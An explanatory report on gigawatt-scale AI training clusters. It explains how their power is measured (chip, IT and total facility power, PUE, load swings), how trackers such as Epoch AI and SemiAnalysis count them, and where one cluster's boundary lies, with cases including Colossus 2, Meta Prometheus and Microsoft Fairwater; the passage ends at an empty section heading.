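# Gigawatt-scale AI training clusters: defining them and tracking their construction and energisation

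## What a gigawatt AI training cluster is and why people track it

A gigawatt-scale AI training cluster is a site, usually a campus of several large buildings, that can use about one billion watts of electricity. That figure may cover only the AI computers or the whole facility. Companies build these sites to develop and run large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The first came into service in the United States in 2026. Their owners disclose little, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few research groups and data firms that study satellite images, permits and company statements.

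### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses electricity. A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a million make a megawatt (MW) and a billion make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, and its usual unit is the watt-hour. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours and uses 200 watt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. That is roughly as much as Seattle, which uses about 9 million according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

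A one-gigawatt site can draw at most one gigawatt at a time, but few sites run at constant full load. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the site would use roughly 5.3 to 7 million megawatt-hours a year.

### From chip to campus

The smallest unit of a cluster is the chip. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which was the standard one in 2024 and which analysts still use as a yardstick, draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated how much power the equipment around it adds. A server, the box that holds eight of these chips, also contains ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, which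 add about 575 watts per chip. Storage machines, network switches and the optical parts that send data down glass fibre add roughly another 10 percent. The total is about 1,400 watts per chip, or 140 MW for 100,000 chips, which Patel and Nishball round up to 150 MW. This is IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling.

Servers sit in racks, cabinets about the size of a fridge. A rack uses little power itself, but it concentrates the load. Racks in an ordinary data centre commonly draw 10 kW each. Nvidia's GB200 rack, the generation after the H100, holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays and draws about 120 kW, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* documentation. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts each of those GPUs at 1,200 watts, close to the average draw of an American household. Air cannot carry that much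 heat out of so small a space, so operators run liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips.

The second large addition is the power for cooling and running the building, including chillers, pumps, fans, power conversion and lighting. Together with IT power, this makes up total facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others, unless evidence about a site suggests otherwise. At 1.4 times, the H100's 1,400 watts become about 1,960, of which only 36 percent reaches the chip. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) similarly puts the chips' share at less than half. In this example, the other parts of the server use about as much power as the cooling and the building do.

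A campus has several of these buildings plus shared equipment: a substation, longer cables and sometimes a gas power plant. Epoch AI estimates total facility power at 147 MW per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, so the 1.2 GW that the developer Crusoe plans there amounts to about eight buildings. Connecting equipment over longer distances also takes some extra power. According to Patel and Nishball, one type of network switch uses 747 watts with short copper cables but up to 1,500 watts with optical ones.

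A gigawatt of IT power would supply about 7,300 GB200 racks, or about 525,000 GPUs, if network and storage equipment add 14 percent to the racks' own load.

### Why training needs so many chips in one place

Training produces a model. Software runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request.

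Training a model takes far more computation than answering a question with it. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in the 8-bit format common in training, and Patel and Nishball report that laboratories get up to 35 percent of this peak in practice. At that rate, one chip would need some 23,000 years, while a hundred thousand would need about twelve weeks if they could all work on the same job. A chatbot's answer takes around 10¹⁴ calculations according to Ostrovsky, which one H100 at its peak could do in less than a tenth of a second.

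Memory forces chips together as well. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, the weights and the running records that training keeps about them can fill 10.8 terabytes, Patel and Nishball calculate. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 135 of them merely to store the thing. Engineers split the job in ways that match the speed of the links:

- Within a server, all eight chips share the arithmetic of each layer of the model and exchange results several times per layer. This needs the fastest connections.
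- Between nearby servers, each machine handles a few layers and passes its output to the next.
- Between larger groups of machines, each group trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the groups combine their corrections after every step. This needs the least traffic, so it can cross the slower links between buildings.

Since every group of chips must finish a step before any can start the next, one slow or broken part can hold up the whole run. If a network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links can expect a failure about every 26 minutes. More chips and longer connections make the problem worse, so builders prefer to keep a run on one campus where they can. Companies can also join distant sites by fibre, but this makes the run somewhat slower and less reliable.

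Inference does not need one giant machine, and the same buildings can be used for training or inference. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies also use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run. "Training cluster" is therefore a loose name for most of these sites. It describes what the hardware could do together, and outsiders rarely know what it is doing on a given day.

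### From Colossus 1 to the first gigawatt

Accounts of the recent growth usually start with Colossus 1, which xAI built in a converted factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened in late summer 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, after 122 days of work. Epoch AI has since tracked the record for computing capacity at a single site, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, whatever chips a site contains.

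| Date | Record site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle campus, used by Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

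A line fitted to these records gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit uses only ten observations, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI reran it 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or between a doubling every ten months and one every five. Later data are consistent with the central figure. By late November 2026, Epoch AI credited SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost fifteen times as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened just under 27 months earlier. That growth is equivalent to a doubling every 6.9 months.

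Power has grown more slowly than computing. The record for IT power at one site doubled every ten months over much the same period, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so computing per watt at record sites must have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, mostly through newer chips. Using the seven-month figure to forecast electricity demand would therefore produce a large overestimate within a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that two sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, had more than a gigawatt of IT power by late November 2026.

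### What people do with the numbers

One use of tracking these clusters is to forecast how large training runs can become. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later would need around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It reasoned that Grok 4 had used about 100,000 and that the computing behind leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Analysts can compare this projection with a list of sites to gauge whether one campus will be enough or companies will have to train across several. The projection's weakness is that it assumes runs stay the same length. A company that trains for twice as long needs half the chips, as Epoch AI acknowledged in a note.

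Electricity planners have a more immediate reason to track these clusters, because expecting too little load risks shortages and expecting too much can make everyone pay for the mistake. Epoch AI estimated that 30 GW of AI data centres would take up about 5 percent of American generation but 90 percent of Britain's, so a single gigawatt site in Britain would take about 3 percent of the national supply. Ostrovsky describes a current dispute over forecasts in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, where wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76 percent higher than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's faulty forecasts more than any load that had already arrived.

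Tracking also lets outsiders check what companies announce. Large sites open in stages, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that announcements often leave the stages unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of Colossus 1 and of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the official accounts, and found discrepancies at both. Musk's claim that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt training cluster could be checked in the same way.

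The figures matter to governments because they bear on export controls and on any future agreement to limit AI development, which would need some means of verification. In November 2026, for instance, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site. Satellite images alone would not establish a site's computing capacity. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from above. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that overhead cameras cannot see the chips inside a building, and argues for using images as one check among several.

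### Who does the tracking

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, is an independent nonprofit that publishes its data free under an open licence. It also sells custom research and advice. Its database grew from 13 American sites in November 2025 to 99 sites a year later. Epoch AI publishes the formulas behind its estimates so that readers can redo the calculations. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's installed AI computing, with a range from 30 to 79 percent.

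SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Patel and Nishball's articles, also uses satellite images, but it earns its money from subscriptions and from selling industry models, including one for data centres and one for energy. The public sees only what the firm publishes in its newsletter. SynMax, which analyses satellite images for energy traders and other clients, and Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm that follows energy projects, also sell their data. Paying customers may well get fresher or fuller figures, but outsiders have a harder time testing them, so public debate relies heavily on Epoch AI. Even work that appears separate can share sources. The Federation of American Scientists report, for example, was written by someone who had contributed to Epoch AI's database, and it drew on information collected for that database.

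### Three choices behind every count

Two careful trackers can disagree about whether a site is a gigawatt cluster, because each has to choose a power figure, a boundary and a stage of completion. For example, a campus with 800 MW of IT power might pass one gigawatt only when measured by total facility power, which is 1,040 MW if cooling and other loads add 30 percent. If the campus runs at 70 percent of that total on average, it draws about 730 MW.

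The boundary matters most when a company owns several groups of buildings a few kilometres apart. Together they may reach a gigawatt even if no single group does, whether or not cables connect their chips to work on the same training job.

Announcements can also come years before a data centre operates. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans for the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, with an expected capacity of one gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that its first computers will be working in January 2028. On that schedule, a list of announced sites would include Hyperion for two and a half years before it trained any models.

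## Which power figure counts as the gigawatt

An AI site can have seven different power figures in megawatts, all correct: chip power, server power, IT power, total facility power, the grid capacity it has contracted, the capacity of its own generators, and the power measured at its electricity meter. Companies and trackers often quote one of these without saying which, even though total facility power can be two and a half times chip power.

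### From the chip to the whole facility

Chip power is the most that a single AI chip may use, a rating engineers call thermal design power because the cooling has to remove that much heat. A data sheet from NVIDIA (2026) lists a maximum of 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200 rack and 1,000 watts for the B200 in eight-chip servers. Nvidia describes both limits as configurable, so an owner can choose a lower one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta did so at a site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced the chip's power by 16.7 percent but its performance by only 5 percent. The saving left room for more chips on the same electrical supply. Meta first set the limit at 960 watts and later raised it to 1,020.

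Server power covers everything in the server, and IT power adds the network and storage equipment elsewhere in the building. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses this formula:

> IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 comes from expert advice and from Nvidia's reference design for the GB200. Epoch AI applies it to every type of chip, so it is less secure for the ones that Google and Amazon design themselves. A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

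> Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI uses a default peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large operators, and 1.4 for all other operators.

Ordinary PUE compares energy used over a period, usually a year, and tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling load varies with the weather. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT equipment, and cooling and other building loads take 40 MW on the hottest afternoon but 15 MW on a cool night. The owner has to build for 140 MW, so the peak PUE is 1.4, even if the ratio over the year is nearer 1.25. At one of Meta's switchboards, cooling power rose in the summer of 2025 and for short intervals exceeded what the planners had allowed.

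Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. Epoch AI's default peak of 1.4 is slightly below Uptime's average, which makes sense if new AI sites are more efficient than the typical large data centre. That is plausible but an assumption.

Meta's site is an example of a data centre with several power figures. Ardestani and colleagues call it a 150 MW data centre. It has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, for a total of sixty switchboards. Meta used to plan on 2.5 MW of IT load per switchboard, or 150 MW for sixty. For this cluster it planned on 2.7 MW, plus 0.3 MW for cooling. The totals are therefore 162 MW of IT power and 180 MW for the facility, a facility-to-IT ratio of only 1.11. The ratio would be slightly higher if Meta did not count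 the racks that cool the liquid from the chips as part of the IT load.

### What the suppliers can deliver

Contracted grid supply is the most power a utility has agreed to deliver to the site, which is different from the "contracted" power that AI companies report to investors. It can exceed what the site can use, if the owner has reserved power for later buildings, or fall short of it. In May 2025, Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the Memphis utility and had requested another 150 MW, according to the data firm Cleanview. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 340 MW as of June 2026, so even the full 300 MW would not run all the computers at their limit, and the cooling would need power too.

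On-site generating capacity is what the site's own turbines, engines or other generators can produce. The generators can be some distance from the computers. Those for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and feed the data centre through their own cables. Generators' total nameplate capacity overstates the dependable supply, since operators need spare units for repairs and breakdowns. Adding it to the grid contract can also count the same load twice, because an owner may run turbines until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup.

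Supply figures are a poor measure of a site's size on their own, but they are a useful check because a site can only briefly use more power than it receives.

### How many chips make a gigawatt

SpaceX gave unusually specific numbers for Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this as server power, or 1.91 kW per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power, or 2.18 kW per chip. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need about 335 MW.

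| What the gigawatt measures | Power per GB200 chip | Chips in one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 1.20 kW | 833,000 |
| Server power | 1.91 kW | 524,000 |
| IT power | 2.18 kW | 460,000 |
| Total facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 2.61 kW | 383,000 |
| Total facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 3.05 kW | 328,000 |

The figure of 460,000 chips depends on Epoch AI's reading of "compute power", and another reading fits about as well. Nvidia's figure for a full GB200 rack comes to 1.90 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, 110,000 chips need 209 MW, almost exactly the number in the filing. SpaceX may have meant IT power, in which case 239 MW is too high and a gigawatt of IT power would supply about 525,000 chips. Meta's planning figures come to 1.95 kW per chip, which falls between the two readings, though Meta ran its chips below their rating and gave them twice the usual network bandwidth.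 A range of 460,000 to 525,000 chips per gigawatt is safer than either number.

The range also shifts with each generation of hardware. The GB300, the GB200's successor, has a limit of 1,400 watts per chip, according to technical notes by Glenn Lockwood. SpaceX's second cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW of compute power, which Epoch AI interprets as 2.28 kW of IT power per chip, or about 439,000 chips per gigawatt. The chip's rating rose 17 percent, but the disclosed power per chip rose only 5 percent. If SpaceX's rounded numbers are accurate, scaling an old estimate by the new rating would have overestimated power per chip.

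A cluster with fewer chips per gigawatt can still do more computing. Meta calculated that its 150 MW site could have held 108,000 H100s, or 720,000 per gigawatt. Meta expected a smaller number of GB200s to deliver 1.9 times the total output, because each does 2.4 times as much work as an H100, even at 960 watts.

### Recounting the five largest sites

In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked the largest sites by IT power. The other columns below are calculated from those figures using Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to IT power, with 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. Epoch AI's records support 1.4 at Abilene, listing 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power there at an earlier stage. Average draw is estimated at 60 to 80 percent of total facility power, Epoch AI's general range for data centres.

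| Site | IT power (MW) | Total facility power (MW) | Average draw (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,744 | 1,047–1,396 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,244 | 747–996 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,154 | 692–923 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 811 | 487–649 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 763 | 458–611 |
| **Sites above 1,000 MW** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

If average draw covers only the IT equipment, the count falls to zero, because 80 percent of Colossus 2's IT power is 997 MW.

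Some of these results could easily change. With a peak PUE of 1.2, Abilene would need 989 MW and fall below one gigawatt. The IT power estimates have a larger error. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is 741 to 1,452 MW. The same ranking, dated 6 November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, so a count by IT power that day would have included one gigawatt site instead of the two in the later count.

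Describing capacity as consumption adds an error that better estimates cannot fix. Epoch AI's summary of its late-November data describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW", but the notes to the 6 November ranking make clear that the figures throughout the series are capacities. Reading this one as consumption would imply that the computers use 10.9 million megawatt-hours a year. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use between 6.5 and 8.7 million. At 60 percent, the overestimate would equal about half of Seattle's annual consumption.

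The IT power figure of 1,246 MW is also a reasonable estimate of the entire site's average draw. IT power leaves out cooling and other loads but includes idle capacity, and these roughly cancel. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and average draw at 70 percent of peak, the site would draw 98 percent of its IT power on average. The estimate doesn't hold for a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, where average draw would be about 84 percent of IT power.

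### Why the load swings

Besides idle time and maintenance, training itself keeps average power use below capacity, because all the chips on a job work and wait together. Thousands of GPUs draw heavily while they calculate, then drop back together while they exchange results or wait for the system to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can restart after a failure (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026). *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly during such an exchange.

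*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's power draw at 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. With losses in the power supplies included, the swing in grid load is 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips switching together. The swings repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. If the chips are busy 80 percent of the time, as the study assumes, they average 580 watts each, or 83 percent of their peak, when every chip is working and there are no gaps between jobs.

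Grid operators have seen similar patterns from outside. After a line outage, engineers at Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, noticed power swings at a substation that serves a data centre. Vanfretti (2026) examined measurements over longer periods and found that the load itself was cycling, although the swings had initially looked like a stability problem. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the frequency as about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. The paper also explains that the fastest changes never reach the grid because a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the alternating current. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but the facility as a whole needs roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp.

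Some utilities now limit the swings. Southern Company, in the American Southeast, allows a facility at most 10 MW of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. The main component of the calculated swing for 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of 24.9 MW, about two and a half times as much, so owners have to smooth the load. *EasyRider* proposes batteries and filters in each rack. Meta wrote software that fills the pauses with pointless calculations, which draw up to 800 watts per GB200. The software eliminated the pulses from training and slowed the real work by less than 3 percent. It also raises average draw, so a steady reading close to capacity does not prove that the chips are doing useful work all the time.

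Over hours and days, the load follows the queue of jobs. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how the number of busy machines rises through the working day, falls overnight, and also varies over the week and the season. The load at a site that runs one enormous job for months should vary less in this way, but a fault in the job can idle most of the site at once.

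The peaks of different components rarely coincide either. The maximum ratings of the parts in one of Meta's racks, with 36 GPUs at 960 watts, add up to 72.1 kW, almost 50 percent more than the 49.2 kW Meta budgets for the rack. A peak figure also depends on the period over which power is averaged. Meta's control system averages power over seven seconds before it reacts, because a main switchboard can carry 20 percent more than its rating for about 45 seconds before the breaker trips. The choice of instrument also affects the figure, since the sensors in Meta's rack power supplies consistently read higher than an oscilloscope on the same rack.

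These distinctions help to explain why the electricity industry quotes higher utilisation than Epoch AI. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study paid for by the data-centre company CloudHQ, puts the load factor of data centres at 80 to 90 percent. Load factor is a site's average demand divided by the highest demand it reached. Epoch AI divides average demand by capacity, which the site may never reach. A site with 1,000 MW of capacity, a highest demand of 800 MW and an average of 680 MW has a load factor of 85 percent and uses 68 percent of its capacity. The website themariojude collects examples of investors and consultants who confuse the two measures, including an investment firm that calculated data-centre capacity from a 90 percent load factor.

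### Who prefers which figure

Grid engineers are concerned with the whole facility's demand at its connection, since the grid has to supply the chillers as well as the chips. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* that losing one large facility can disturb the system as much as losing a large power station. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power after a single fault on a transmission line, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. Measuring those sites by their grid draw a minute later would have understated their capacity, which had not changed. Meter readings at the connection often don't show whether a site has switched to batteries or paused its computing.

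Utilities also need the contracted figure, because they build lines and power stations to meet it. Many charge large customers for their peak demand as well as their total energy, and some newer tariffs include a minimum demand charge that the customer owes even if the load never appears. A gigawatt contract can therefore affect a utility's finances years before the computers are running. Fuel use, emissions and the effect on a region's electricity supply depend instead on drawn power, which outsiders can rarely observe.

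Developers have an obvious reason to announce total facility power, since it is the larger number. It also determines the land, substations and cooling they must buy, so announcing it is not dishonest. Crusoe's 1.2 GW for Abilene is a total facility figure, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's 824 MW of IT power. Chip power and server power are useful for checking a claimed GPU count, but they exclude other equipment that a training job needs.

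IT power is arguably the best power figure for measuring the size of an AI cluster. It includes everything that takes part in the computing, and it doesn't make a site in a hot climate look larger because it needs bigger chillers. However, some chips do more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 1.019 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW and New Carlisle has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, so Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity on less power. H100-equivalents measure that capacity more directly, but outsiders usually have to infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened, which adds another guess to the estimate of power.

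## Where one cluster ends and another begins

Microsoft has two Fairwater AI sites, one outside Atlanta and one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The first has 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and the second has 369 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. A dedicated fibre network joins them, and together they have 1,005 MW. On these figures, Microsoft has a gigawatt cluster only if the two sites count as one.

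### Five possible boundaries

A single building is the easiest unit to observe and date, but it is too small for the largest training jobs. The trade site Converge Digest reported that Meta emptied five adjacent data centres to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s, dug new fibre trenches and quadrupled the network's capacity. At 1,400 watts per chip, that cluster needed about 180 MW of IT power. A tracker who counted each building separately would have listed five sites of about 36 MW each.

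A fenced plot is easy to check because its owner and boundary are on record. However, companies buy land as it comes up for sale, and some of a site's equipment may stand on a neighbour's property. When Epoch AI measures a campus's area, it includes adjacent substations regardless of who owns the land, and leaves out power plants further away.

An owner's campus includes neighbouring plots, but "owner" can mean the landlord or the company that bought the chips, and a third company may use them. At Fairwater Atlanta, the developer QTS is the landlord, Microsoft owns the chips, and OpenAI is probably the main user.

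A grid connection is the natural boundary for a utility, which has to serve everything behind it. This boundary suits clusters less well, since one campus can have several connections and some of its buildings may have none.

The last candidate for the boundary is the network. Chips can work on the same job only if data passes between them quickly enough, so this boundary comes closest to what "training cluster" means. It is also the hardest to observe, because fibre runs underground and companies rarely publish its capacity.

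### The definitions in use

Epoch AI treats one or more buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, run specialised AI hardware, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km, though it sets no hard limit. The buildings need not be networked together. This rule defines a campus, and outsiders can usually apply it with a map and some knowledge of who owns what.

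SemiAnalysis has used a stricter idea, the "single-coherent cluster", which seems to mean a set of chips that can all work on one job, regardless of site boundaries. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (September 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster of this kind, with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. They treated Google separately because of its skill at training across several data centres.

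Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis ranking of "AI supercomputers" that can spread training over several linked campuses. Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, took the top two places, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus came fourth. In Epoch AI's data at the time, New Carlisle was the first to reach a gigawatt. The two lists could disagree like this even if both trackers were right about every building.

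The main academic definition is narrower than the one in Epoch AI's database, which requires only that buildings be "near each other". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system that "can support training large-scale AI models, deployed on a contiguous campus". The system must contain suitable chips and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025, when Colossus 1 led with 200,000 chips, the threshold was about 2,000 chips of the same kind. Measured against Colossus 2 in late November 2026, it would be nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents. Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with Epoch AI.

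For a while, clusters also had a legal definition under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions, this applied to any group of machines that stood together in a "single datacenter", had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). Two machines counted as connected even if the links between them ran through other machines. The order is now defunct (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*), but it is still a useful model for drafting a reporting rule.

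The computing threshold is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 16-bit, and the clause doesn't specify which precision applies. The network threshold excludes almost no modern cluster, since Meta now gives each GPU in its GB200 racks 800 gigabits per second. The clause's scope therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "single datacenter", which it doesn't define.

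### Three cases

The table applies several of these boundaries to Epoch AI's estimates for autumn 2026. Figures are in megawatts of IT power, except in the last row, which multiplies IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2. Where Epoch AI gives one total for several buildings, the first row uses the average per building.

| Boundary | Meta Prometheus | Google, Nebraska and Iowa | Microsoft Fairwater |
|---|---|---|---|
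| One building | 26–61 | 79–141 | 159–369 |
| Nearby buildings, one owner | 676 | 237, 237, 237 and 141 | 636 and 369 |
| One network | 676 | 852 | 1,005 |
| One network, total facility power | 811 | 1,022 | 1,206 |

Meta's Prometheus cluster runs the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of traditional data-centre buildings, colocation halls (space in another company's data centre) and weatherproof tents. It estimates that eighteen buildings were in service at the end of November 2026. While searching the park for parts of Prometheus, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites, and Google has a campus across the road. A rule based on distance alone would therefore count four competitors' sites as one cluster.

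Defining a cluster by its plot of land would split Prometheus into more than one cluster. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* uses the name "Prometheus" for a 740-acre site at a single address, with five traditional buildings and seven tents. Epoch AI also includes the QTS and Vantage colocation halls and a northern group of tents on a newer Meta site. Six of those northern tents are in use and total about 154 MW. If the newer site doesn't border the rest, the largest "contiguous campus" at Prometheus has at most 522 MW.

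The power supply divides it differently again. According to Cleanview, two 200 MW gas plants each supply a group of six tents, while other buildings use the grid. Epoch AI's figures imply 154 MW of IT power for each group of tents and 368 MW elsewhere. Cleanview expects Meta to connect the gas-powered tents to the grid once its ten-year agreement with the gas company Williams expires. A rule based on grid connections could then count several sites as one, even if no chips had moved.

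Whether Prometheus counts as a gigawatt site depends on whether the cluster includes buildings that Meta doesn't own. Epoch AI projects 1,022 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028, but 192 MW of that is in three Vantage halls due to open in 2027. Requiring Meta to own the buildings as well as the chips would exclude those halls and the QTS space, leaving less than 830 MW.

Prometheus also shows the gap in the executive order. A tent holds about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is under the threshold. If "single datacenter" meant a single building, Meta could have left out of its report all twelve working tents, which hold 46 percent of the site's computing capacity. If it meant the campus, Meta would have had to report a cluster with fifteen times the threshold capacity.

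Meta treats buildings joined by one network as a single cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several types of building, joined by miles of fibre and "functioning as a single machine". Meta expects roughly a million GPUs at full scale. At 440,000 to 525,000 GPUs per gigawatt of IT power, a million would need about two gigawatts, twice what Epoch AI projects for New Albany. The paper describes those GPUs as "distributed", so Meta may intend to include buildings elsewhere.

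Epoch AI's database lists Google's sites in Nebraska and Iowa as four entries: *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Lincoln*. None is near a gigawatt on its own. Council Bluffs is across the Missouri River from Omaha, and Papillion is an Omaha suburb, but Lincoln is about 80 km away. The three sites in the Omaha area have 711 MW of IT power and need about 853 MW in total. Adding Lincoln raises these figures to 852 MW and 1,022 MW, so the group reaches a gigawatt of total facility power only if it includes Lincoln. Based on Epoch AI's construction dates, all four sites together would pass a gigawatt of IT power in January 2028.

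The evidence that these sites work as one cluster is thin. SemiAnalysis groups the Omaha and Council Bluffs campuses and rates Google as the most skilled company at training across data centres, but this doesn't show which of these buildings have shared a training job. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of three of the sites and names no user at Lincoln. The chips also differ between sites. Papillion has older generations and gets 101,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW, while Lincoln gets 198,000 from 141 MW. A job that ran on both would have to give the older chips less work, or the newer ones would be idle much of the time.

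Microsoft's Fairwater is the clearest case of an owner claiming that distant sites form one system. Its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. They are two data centres under Epoch AI's rule, the academic definition and the executive order, and count as one only if the boundary is the network. Together they would be the second-largest system in the world by computing capacity, with 1.215 million H100-equivalents to Colossus 2's 1.475 million. The combined system would also have passed a gigawatt of IT power on 14 June 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth Atlanta buildings came into service.

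The timing of Microsoft's announcement is a reason for caution. Microsoft presented the two sites as one linked "superfactory" in November 2025, but Epoch AI dates the start of operations in Wisconsin to 16 April 2026, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported the first data centre there as finished only in June. By Epoch AI's date, the superfactory was still largely a plan for the first five months after the announcement, with only one of its two sites operating.

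### What distance does to training

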